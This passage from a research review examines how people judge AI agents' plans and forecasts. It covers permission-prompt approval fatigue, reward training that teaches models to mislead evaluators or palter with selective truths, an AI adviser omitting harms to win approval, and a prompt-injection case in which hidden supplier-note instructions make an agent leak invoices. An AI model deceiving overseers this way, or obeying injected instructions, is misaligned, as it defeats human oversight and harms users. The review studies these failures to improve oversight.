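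| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly varied, although the results ranged from complete failure to almost complete success. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, people trusted an average of 87% of both the correct and the flawed plans, a d' of about zero.

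He and colleagues count trust as misplaced whenever the plan had a flaw. This is a little harsh, because the flawed plan for the credit card usually worked, so people had some reason to trust it. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so even a perfect judge of plans would have approved it and often got a bad result.

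The flaw in the currency plan was easy to overlook. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, as a tutorial had explained, so it left out one of the transactions. But someone reading quickly would think the plan covered everything the user had asked for.

The experiment was limited to six tasks and an agent that used GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones. Newer agents make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that could make the remaining ones harder to notice. The flawed plans were also all for tasks that people saw as riskier. This probably made people seem better at telling flawed plans from sound ones than they were, because those who saw more risk in a task tended to trust the plan less.

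Letting people edit the plans didn't improve their judgment. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, but their trust matched the quality of the plan only about half the time, as in the other groups. Their edits raised the currency plan's success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%, but also damaged plans that had been correct. The average quality of the alarm plan, on a 5-point scale, fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in another. Editing was also more mentally demanding and more frustrating.

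Checking each action during execution helped more with the trip to Japan, where the success rate rose from about 5% to about 22%. The mistake became visible only when the agent proposed a particular itinerary, so reviewing the plan, however carefully, would not have caught it.

He and colleagues varied how much control people had, but not how the agent presented the plan. Everyone saw one list of steps, without a forecast of the result or the alternative paths that some newer interfaces display. A forecast might have exposed the currency mistake by showing the wrong final balances, depending on how it was produced. A language model writing down what it expected would probably have assumed that both transactions would go through. If the software had instead run the plan in a test account and reported the balances, the missing transaction would have shown up. A few numbers from such a trial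 run could have been more useful here than a detailed description of a successful exchange.

### A plan mode for spreadsheets

People may like having a plan even when it doesn't improve the result. Kumar and colleagues built a plan mode for an AI agent that works on spreadsheets. In this mode, the agent asked questions and then presented a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps, without technical detail, before starting work. In the ordinary mode, it started work at once. Twenty-four people used each mode for one task, such as making a household budget or choosing a holiday from a table of destinations.

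The participants preferred plan mode on almost every question about creativity and working with the agent. But their finished spreadsheets had similar features in both modes, and participants were about equally satisfied with the results. With plan mode, they went back to refine the spreadsheet less often (1.4 times on average, compared with 2.2) but spent slightly longer on the whole task (10.4 minutes, compared with 8.8).

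Only 10 of the 24 people made any change to the first plan they saw. Two edited the steps directly, although 14 spoke well of being able to. People may have approved plans without much thought, or the plans may have been good because people had already answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions by the time they saw one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since nobody planted mistakes in the plans. Usage records from coding agents cover far more approvals but can't separate them either.

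For the same reason, it's unclear how much of the preference for plan mode came from the plans. The questions drew out 44% of everything people asked for, and they may have been what people valued. Plan mode also came with a longer tutorial and unfamiliar controls. If the questions explain the preference, the bus officer might gain more from an AI system that first asked about the cemetery and the hospital than from one that presented a more polished plan.

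People's preferences predicted their results poorly, as they did for Smallman and St. John's naval users, but here people did no worse with the tool they preferred.

### Plans for putting things right

In all these experiments, people judged one recommendation or plan at a time, but Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked people to choose between two plans. In each scenario, an AI agent had already caused some harm, such as by sending out hospital data without proper consent, and both plans proposed a way to deal with it. People with programming skills compared 1,130 pairs of plans, rating each plan from 1 to 5 on eight qualities and then choosing the one they would want the agent to carry out.

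With the other ratings held constant, the odds that a person would choose a plan rose by about 29% for each extra point for speed and about 28% for each extra point for focus, but fell by about 27% for each extra point for comprehensiveness. The other five ratings, including the likelihood of success, made no significant difference.

Comprehensiveness here meant how much of the harm the plan dealt with, not how detailed its description was. A plan to wipe the disk and reinstall everything is very comprehensive but takes one short sentence to describe. Li and colleagues didn't vary how the plans were presented, so their results don't show whether people prefer short descriptions or long ones.

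Because the other ratings are held constant, the figure for comprehensiveness compares plans that a person considered equally quick, focused, likely to succeed and good at preventing a repeat. If one of these plans still seemed more comprehensive, its extra measures apparently did nothing for any of those aims, so it makes sense that people didn't want them. The ratings also came from the same people who made the choices, so someone who liked a plan for another reason may have rated it as faster and more focused because they liked it.

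The setting also matters, because people who have just suffered harm from an AI agent have good reasons to want a quick and limited response, while city officials with a year to redesign a bus network might value thoroughness more.

Two raters who judged the same pair of plans also agreed only slightly more often than chance (kappa = 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If both plans in a pair were equally likely to win, that kappa would mean two raters chose the same plan about 57% of the time. A city that tested two forecast formats on a handful of officers could easily mistake differences between the officers for an effect of the format.

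Li and colleagues then used the choices to train a model that predicts which plan people will prefer. For each of 50 new incidents, an agent generated several plans, and the model picked the one it predicted people would like best. This is a small version of the search Armstrong warned about, in which a system selects plans for their appeal to the person who approves them.

In this case the selection seems to have helped. Other people compared videos of what the agents had done, and they preferred the agent with the trained model to the basic agent in about two-thirds of comparisons. Because they judged completed actions instead of proposals, a plan that only looked good should have had little advantage. However, they used the same list of qualities as the original raters and may have shared their blind spots. The agent also chose among only a few plans, and nothing led it to search for ones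 that would fool people.

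## Records of approval in deployed AI systems

Most of the experiments with AI plans involved at most a few hundred people, who usually worked on invented tasks. Deployed AI agents ask for approval far more often, and about real work. Before Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs a command that could change something, it can show the command in a permission prompt and wait for a yes or no. It can also present a plan for approval before it starts a larger piece of work.

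Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. These figures don't show that richer presentation makes people stricter, because plans differ from one-line commands in many ways besides explaining much more.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

A typical command might run some tests or install a standard package, and users rarely have a good reason to refuse it. A plan commits the agent to a whole approach, and the agent has often had to guess what the user wants. Users may reject plans more often than commands because plans are more often wrong and a wrong plan wastes more of their time.

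Users also see plans at a better time to criticize them, because rejecting a plan before work has started loses very little. A permission prompt interrupts a task that the user wants finished, and according to Anthropic, developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

People also seem to have stronger opinions about the content of plans, which largely propose what to do, than about single commands, which are details of how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a language model to identify the decisions in each. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of those about how to do it.

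A rejection may also be a request for changes. Suppose users reject each version of a plan 39% of the time, and the agent revises it whenever they do. By the third version, 94% of users would have approved one (1 − 0.39³). The records would still show a 39% rejection rate, although hardly anyone had given up on a plan. In Kumar and colleagues' spreadsheet study, an interface that counted every change to a first plan as a rejection would have recorded a 42% rejection rate.

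To measure the effect of presentation, Anthropic would have to randomly assign users to see different forms of the same plan. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised field test of another coding agent in which a visible task list raised users' ratings by 3.1%. But the list also changed how the agent worked, and only about 5% of users gave ratings.

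### Approval as a habit

An approval rate of 97% could come from careful users who find little to object to, or from users who click without reading. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time, and someone who read every command closely would have an approval rate almost as high as theirs.

Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it reported a 93% approval rate and blamed "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If that figure is comparable to the later one, the share of prompts users reject has fallen by more than half. But the agent's models also improved between the two posts, so there may have been fewer commands worth rejecting.

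The 97% figure excludes commands that never produced a prompt, and many users have stopped some prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves certain shell commands, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

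Users who approve fewer actions can still oversee an agent closely. The Decoder reports that in another Anthropic study, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking each step to watching for problems.

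### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a bad command. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

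Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts.

This looks like habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the number of prompts each tester had seen was random. People who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner, so the later group may have been less careful from the start.

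The drop could also mean either that the testers became worse at telling dangerous commands from ordinary ones or that they became more willing to approve any command. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused ordinary commands, which is needed to tell which happened. If they began by refusing 3% of them, as real users do, d' early in a session would be about 0.9, counting refusals of dangerous commands as hits and refusals of ordinary ones as false alarms. If they still refused 3% of ordinary commands after 50 prompts, d' would have fallen to about 0.2, and they would have become much worse at telling the two apart. But if they were by then refusing only 0.5% of ordinary commands, d' would still be about 0.9, and they would only have become more willing to approve.

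The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than real users, but they knew about the evaluation, which may have made them more careful.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for its new default setting, "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks each command instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study, so the testers' low score is a large part of the company's case. The score may still be accurate, but Anthropic chose the comparison. In its earlier post, the company conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

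In the bus officer's case, the study is better evidence about the effect of the number of approvals than about the effect of each forecast's richness. If the AI system required separate approval for changes at each of 900 stops, the officer might well be skimming by the fiftieth. A simulation of each stop would take longer to review than a line of text, and the officer might skim the simulations too.

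### Length and formatting in public votes

Another kind of record shows which of two AI answers people prefer. On LMArena, a public website now called Arena, visitors ask a question, get answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the answer they like better. The site uses these votes to rank the models, and its researchers have tried to estimate how much an answer's presentation affects its chance of winning.

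The rankings use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to calculate the strength of competitors from the results of their contests. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the organisation that started the site, describes a version with extra terms for style:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j + b·x)))

Here s_i and s_j are the strengths of the two AI models, x contains the differences in style between their answers, and b contains a coefficient for each difference. The software finds the strengths and coefficients that best fit all the votes.

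To compare the lengths of two answers, the method divides the difference in length by the total length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by about 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The method then rescales the results so that researchers can compare coefficients for different features. With the usual rescaling, one unit is one standard deviation.

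The latest coefficients come from LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which runs to October 2026, lists later changes to the method but no newer coefficients.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with one unit more, if the models are equally strong |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | 55.9% |
| Headings | 0.0290 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.0201 | 50.5% |
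| Bold text | 0.0135 | 50.3% |

Suppose two equally strong models answer the same question, and one answer is a unit ahead on all four features. The coefficients add up to 0.3007, so that answer's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−0.3007)) ≈ 57.5%

Most of this advantage comes from length. Even a small advantage can change a model's rank when many models are about equally strong. When LMSYS first controlled for length and formatting in 2024, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

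The coefficients don't isolate the appeal of presentation, because nobody randomly assigned the length of the answers. LMSYS points out that an answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and better. The coefficients also depend on which other variables are included. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when LMSYS left length out and 0.031 when it included length, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. If LMSYS could include the quality of the content, the coefficient for length might shrink too.

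Tone has a similar problem. Very positive answers beat neutral ones about 64% of the time in LMArena's raw votes, but every coefficient for tone is smaller than 0.05 in the fitted model, which also controls for the strength of the AI models and the length of their answers.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar pattern on another leaderboard. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter, without adjusting for which models wrote the answers. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they unconsciously took the wait as a sign of more thorough work, but acknowledges that there may be another explanation.

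Factors unrelated to content can also influence votes. In May 2026, Arena reported that people in one new set of votes tended to favour the answer on the left, and it added a term to correct for this. The effects of style also vary by task. They were different for answers based on web searches, so Arena went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model for those. The coefficient for length in ordinary chat is therefore unlikely to apply unchanged to bus plans.

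Voting for a chat answer is only a distant proxy for approving a plan. The voter sees the finished answer and slightly changes a ranking, while the officer has only a forecast of what the plan will do and, by approving it, changes a city's buses. Most of the questions in Scale AI's data were also everyday ones, and only 12.4% involved coding.

Voters also choose between two answers, while the officer compares one plan with a threshold. If a simulation made every plan more appealing by the same amount, the effect would therefore not show up in votes.

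### Approvals without known outcomes

Arena also runs a leaderboard for AI agents, where users' decisions are closer to approving real work. When the leaderboard launched in June 2026, Arena counted a task as a confirmed success if the user's final click was "approve" rather than "disapprove". But Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present it as complete. If the user didn't notice and clicked "approve", the task would still count as a success.

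Records of later events can help show whether the work succeeded. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic treated passing tests and saved code changes as evidence of success, but it acknowledges that it couldn't tell whether people later used the code or threw it away. Similarly, a bus network might open on schedule and still leave passengers worse off.

Anthropic has also used an AI model to grade the harm in real sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode. However, all of these sessions had already triggered a safety review. Anthropic hadn't randomly assigned people to the two modes, so the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for what kind of work.

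Even a complete record of how approved plans turned out wouldn't show how well people tell good plans from bad ones, because nobody carries out the plans they reject. Suppose users see 100 plans and approve 61, of which 50 turn out well. The usage records would be the same whether 5 or 30 of the 39 rejected plans were good. If 5 were good, users approved 91% of the good plans and 24% of the bad ones, a d' of about 2.0. If 30 were good, users approved 63% of the good plans and 55% of the bad ones, a d' of about 0.2.

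## Experiments on advice that is true but selective

Forecasts can have gaps, as usage records do, and an AI system whose goal is approval has a reason to choose what to leave out. It could accurately describe the bus plan's faster journeys but leave out that the eastern suburbs will lose their evening service. According to Milgrom's unravelling argument, this wouldn't work, because a sensible officer would treat the silence as bad news. Several experiments have tested whether people treat silence this way.

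### How people interpret silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a game in which a sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver or keep quiet. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions.

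Even slightly too much trust can lead people to approve bad plans. Suppose bus plans have quality scores from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and an officer values any plan without a disclosed score at 4. An AI system that chooses disclosures to win approval will disclose scores of 4 or more and withhold scores of 1, 2 and 3. The withheld scores average 2, so the officer overvalues those plans by two points on average, and the worst plans by three. If the officer approves any plan they value at 3.5 or more, they will approve every plan with a withheld score.

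Feedback may not protect a city official from selective advice, because the official learns how a new bus network performs a year or more after approving it and may never learn which score the AI system withheld.

Receivers in such a game have to guess the sender's strategy. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) removed this difficulty by replacing the sender with a computer that followed a known rule. Participants had to answer questions about the rule correctly before they could start. In each task, the computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average, earning more for accurate answers. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers that were on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding others only if needed to reach a minimum of three,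 and hid the rest. Someone who had guessed "above" could therefore work out that every hidden number was 50, 70 or 90, which is 70 on average.

In one task, the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. People who guessed "above" saw only the four high numbers, which average 130. Counting each of the two hidden numbers as 70 gives 110, the true average of all six. The 74 people in this condition estimated 119.4 on average. A control group of 38 people, who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, estimated 109.8 on average.

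Taken together, people's estimates over all eight tasks fell roughly halfway between the correct answer and the average of the visible numbers, but few individuals' estimates did. Enke looked for the rule that best fitted each person's answers, and for 60% of people it was either to correct fully for the hidden numbers or to ignore them completely. Two officers who read the same selective forecast could therefore disagree sharply, and the more optimistic one may not have thought about what was missing.

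In Enke's experiment, six practice tasks with feedback didn't reduce the neglect, which seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' result. But participants got only three rounds of feedback, each covering two tasks. They learned the true average but not the hidden numbers, so they may not have seen why they were wrong.

Enke then tested whether people struggled to correct for the hidden numbers or never thought of them. In one version, the computer chose at random which numbers to hide, so there was no bias to correct for. Many people still averaged only the numbers they could see. In another, making the arithmetic with the visible numbers harder increased the neglect, even though the hidden numbers were no harder to work out. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half. These results suggest that many people never thought of the hidden numbers.

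This is a particular worry with rich forecasts, because a simulation gives the officer a great deal to take in, and Enke's participants were most likely to forget the missing information when the visible information kept them busy. A question on the approval form about what the forecast leaves out might help and would take almost no effort to add. However, Enke's tasks involved abstract numbers, and an officer who knows the city may notice a missing suburb more easily than a missing number.

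People can also face a selected sample when nobody has tried to mislead them. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence that people in an investment game neglected selection when they learned from others' outcomes. The bias was worse when the others were more sophisticated. Similarly, an officer who studies new bus networks in other cities sees only the plans those cities approved. If the cities chose well, most of these networks will succeed, and the officer may conclude that new networks usually succeed, including the kinds those cities rejected.

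### Deceiving with true statements

Besides withholding information, an adviser can mislead by "paltering", which means actively using true statements to create a false impression. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Artful Paltering*. In one of their examples, a seller's sales have grown for ten years but will be flat next year. When a buyer asks about next year, the seller replies that sales have grown consistently for ten years.

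In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some people chose between telling the truth and lying that it never had. Others chose between telling the truth and paltering by saying that the car drove very smoothly and had started the week before at −5 degrees Fahrenheit.

| | Lie | Palter |
|---|---|---|
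| Chance of a sale if the seller misled the buyer | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of a sale if the seller told the truth | 30% | 30% |
| People who chose to mislead | 55% | 71% |
| Average rating of how ethical the misleading message was (1 to 7) | 2.12 | 4.05 |

More people were willing to palter than to lie, although paltering was less likely to earn them the bonus for a sale. The researchers set the chances of a sale themselves, so this experiment can't show whether paltering helps to make one. In a later experiment, 80 students negotiated face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. Rogers and colleagues report that paltering, like lying, let negotiators claim more of the value, but made talks more likely to break down and damaged the negotiators' reputation once the other side found out.

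They also surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course. Of these, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said they told outright lies that often. These figures need some caution because Francesca Gino, one of the co-authors, has since faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. The Many Co-Authors project records who collected the data for her papers. In its entry for this paper, *Living #49*, three of the other four authors say that she helped collect the data for this survey but not for the paper's other studies, and the fourth doesn't know.

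The preference for paltering could matter for AI systems because people decide how those systems behave. A vendor that would never let its software state a false journey time might accept software that always mentions the most flattering true one. Even if the officer asks directly whether the eastern suburbs will lose their evening buses, the AI system could reply that there will be more evening buses citywide than before. That reply would pass any accuracy check, so the officer would have to notice that it answers a different question.

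### How much AI advisers reveal

The language models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment on cheap talk mostly reported the true number ω plus their own bias b. To measure how much a reader could learn from the messages, the researchers divided the range from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bins. A program learned from logged messages what each kind of message implied about ω, and then estimated ω from messages it hadn't learned from. The measure is the mutual information between the true bin r and the estimated bin c:

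I = Σ p(r,c) × log[p(r,c) / (p(r) × p(c))]

Here p(r,c) is how often a true bin and an estimated bin occur together, and p(r) and p(c) are how often each occurs overall. Dividing I by its largest possible value, which is log 20 when all the bins are equally common, gives a score from 0 to 1. The score is 0 if the messages reveal nothing about ω and 1 if they always identify the right bin. A message that revealed only whether ω was above or below 0.5 would score log 2 / log 20, or about 0.23.

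The researchers tested five values of b and drew 200 values of ω for each combination of model, bias and instruction type. The averages below exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the message format in 16% of cases.

| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

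The models became less informative as their interests diverged from the reader's, as theory predicts, but at every bias above zero they revealed far more than the theory allows. This offers limited reassurance about selective advice, because the models had only one number to report. They could be vague or exaggerate, but they couldn't choose which facts to include. The word "truthful" in the paper's title is also debatable, because when ω is 0.50, a message of "0.62" could be either a false report or a statement of what the adviser would like the reader to do.

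Vagueness wouldn't have helped the models anyway. The program had learned each model's habits, so it could subtract the exaggeration. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the models' own payoffs fell in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what these models would do where vagueness helps them. An officer reading an AI system's first forecast has no earlier messages to learn from, so exaggeration could benefit the system in that case.

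The program's first version also misread some messages badly. At the smallest bias, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stated the correct intervals in most of its messages, but the program gave it a score of 0.17, which rose to 0.54 after a correction. A city that used software to audit how much its AI advisers disclose could make a similar mistake, so someone should read a sample of the messages.

### Training that rewards satisfied users

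A shop assistant who knows many facts about many products has more choice over which ones to mention. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in that role before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth.

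In their main experiment, a user wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The researchers controlled what information the assistant had about the cheapest product and counted how often it said this product had the feature. The results are for Llama-3-8b, a small model that Meta released in 2024.

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Said the product had it, before training | Said the product had it, after training |
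|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If products with and without the feature were equally common, a claim that a product had it would be right 88% of the time before training and 59% afterwards. Most of the change came from the model saying yes more readily, but its claims also became worse at distinguishing products with the feature from those without it (d' fell from about 2.3 to 1.5). The model apparently still had the information. When the researchers estimated its beliefs by asking it separately, its claims matched those beliefs less closely than before training.

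These claims are false or unfounded rather than selective. Liang and colleagues measured paltering separately, using another AI model to classify whether each answer used partial truths to mislead. In the shopping scenarios, paltering rose by 57.8% (probably percentage points) after training, while the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. Paltering rose much less in two other sets of scenarios, by 7.9% for AI assistants in various roles and 4.1% for political questions. The shopping scenarios and the trained models came from the same earlier project, so the largest increase may reflect training for that kind of task.

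Paltering also seemed to do more harm after training. Liang and colleagues related people's purchases to the kinds of misleading language in the answers they had read. With the other kinds held constant, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 on the researchers' scale of user benefit before training and 0.89 afterwards. Unverified claims were associated with a loss of 0.53 after training. But the study did not randomly assign paltering. If an assistant palters mostly when the products are poor, its users would have done badly even with a franker answer.

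The judgments of paltering are also not very reliable. People who rated the same answers barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). The AI judge matched the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases, and in all cases where at least 80% of the raters agreed. Some palters are probably easy to recognise, but many are unclear.

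Paltering depends on a model's instructions as well as on extra training. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini increased its paltering by 9.7% when its instructions described a conflict of interest in which it had to serve both the user and an institution. An AI system that plans a city's bus networks on behalf of a vendor could easily have instructions like that. Telling the same model to reason before answering increased its paltering by 11.5%, so visible reasoning doesn't guarantee a balanced answer.

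### Training that rewards approval

Training on human ratings resembles the search that Armstrong warned about, except that it selects a model's habits instead of a single plan. In an early and influential test, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models either to answer questions about a long text or to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

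For the questions, one version of the reward came from votes on Arena and another from people's judgments of arguments about similar texts. For the programs, the reward was given for passing the two simplest tests, because people who check programs tend to write a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate before and after training | Change in approval rate | Implied change in approvals of right outputs | Implied change in approvals of wrong outputs |
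|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 40.8% to 48.2% | +9.4 | +1.0 | +8.4 |
| Questions, judged arguments | 42.9% to 58.5% | +6.0 | −4.8 | +10.8 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | +14.3 | −0.1 | +14.4 |

The last three columns are in percentage points of all outputs. The two implied changes assume that the share of correct outputs stayed the same, and Wen and colleagues report that it barely rose. Nearly all the extra approvals were of incorrect outputs. If the evaluators had only lowered their threshold for approval, they would normally have approved more correct outputs too, so they seem to have become worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. In the second row, they were less accurate than random guessing would have been.

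Some of the trained models' answers contained invented statistics, and others selectively quoted real fragments of the text that seemed to support the wrong answer. Even evaluators who checked these fragments against the text had difficulty judging them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the outputs improved and misled people far less often.

Later work casts serious doubt on these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

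The experiment is therefore best read as an example of what happens when wrong answers can easily earn a reward, not as an estimate of what ordinary training does. A city could create such a reward by accident if it trained its planning system on officers' approvals and officers usually checked only the hospital stop and the morning rush. The system could then learn to plan well for those and neglect everything else.

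### More facts, less accuracy

Some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that packing a message with facts makes it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 people discussed political issues with language models. They tested 19 models on 707 issues and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

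Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These increases are relative, so a model that had shifted opinions by 8 points would shift them by about 12 after a 51% increase. The methods that worked best tended to make models include more factual claims but also make those claims less accurate.

The number of claims, rather than the false ones in particular, may have persuaded people. A model that has to produce thirty claims in a short conversation will probably run out of solid ones and add doubtful ones, and people may have responded to how many there were without being able to check them. This would fit the votes on Arena, where longer answers won more often, and Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations raised people's confidence without being more accurate.

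A long list of precise figures is therefore weak evidence to the bus officer that an AI system has worked carefully. The officer could ask the system to mark which figures come directly from the city's model and which it has estimated. A summary of three figures is much easier to check completely, although it leaves more out. But Hackenburg and colleagues studied opinions on political issues, where the models argued for one side. An AI system that fills in a fixed template from a simulation has less freedom to add doubtful claims.

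### False, selective and lopsided forecasts

These experiments mix failures that need different safeguards. One failure is a false statement, such as a forecast that no suburb will lose its evening service when one will. Anyone with the new timetable can catch that error. Researchers have tested AI systems most directly for this failure, because they can compare each claim with a known answer.

Checking every statement in a forecast won't reveal that it leaves out the evening timetable. To find the omission, the officer needs to know what other information the AI system had, for instance by having someone compare the forecast with the full simulation results. Studies by Enke and by Jin and colleagues provide good evidence that many people don't allow enough for missing information. Liang and colleagues provide weaker evidence that AI models mislead by choosing which true statements to include.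 None of these researchers randomly assigned people to see either a balanced or a selective forecast of the same AI plan and then counted how many approved it.

A forecast can also mislead by presenting some effects more vividly than others, even if it includes every important gain and loss and states them all truthfully. It might show Amina's ride home in a film and mention the longer walks for 18,000 residents in one line of text. Checks for false statements and omissions would miss this problem, and the experiments on advisers didn't test it. The closest evidence is the bypass surgery study, which varied the number of good and bad testimonials but not how vividly each side was presented.

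## Tests of interfaces for approving plans

A city worried about lopsided forecasts could ban films and stories and give the officer only a few numbers, which would remove most of the presentation appeal. But a sparse summary can also hide harms, and an officer with almost nothing to read may approve plans out of habit. Experiments on approval screens for AI agents give this objection some support.

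### What a sparse screen leaves out

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless by themselves. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send it. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

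Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens. The least detailed gave a short description of the action, and two others added more facts. The fourth had the same facts as the more detailed of those two, but combined the relevant steps into a statement of what the action would do.

| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time | d' | c |
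|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| Exact command added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | −0.56 |
| User's instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | −0.19 |

The values of d' and c are calculated from the approval rates. People with fuller screens were better at telling good requests from bad ones and less inclined to approve everything. With the short description, people approved 73% of requests, although only half of all requests were good.

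The advantage of organising the facts is less certain. After adjustment, the approval rate for bad requests was about 8 percentage points lower with the organised screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 20 points lower to 4 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each screen. Only 20 people used each screen, and Hossain and colleagues don't report assigning them at random.

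Fuller screens can also do more harm than good when bad requests are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are bad and people approve good and bad ones at the rates in the table. Replacing the short description with the organised screen would prevent about 3 bad approvals, but people would reject about 58 more good requests and take nearly five hours longer. Even ignoring the extra time, the change is worthwhile only if a bad approval does at least 19 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. It could easily be worthwhile for a bus network, but probably not for each of 900 stops, where the officer would soon start skimming.

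All the added information was plain text, so the experiment supports giving the officer more facts but does not show whether those facts should be presented as a film.

### Showing the paths an agent did not take

Even a complete account of an agent's work covers only the approach the agent took. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested a display that also shows the alternatives. They gave 48 people with some knowledge of statistics two questions each, such as whether having children affects how often people have affairs. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses of the same data, with results ranging from negative to positive.

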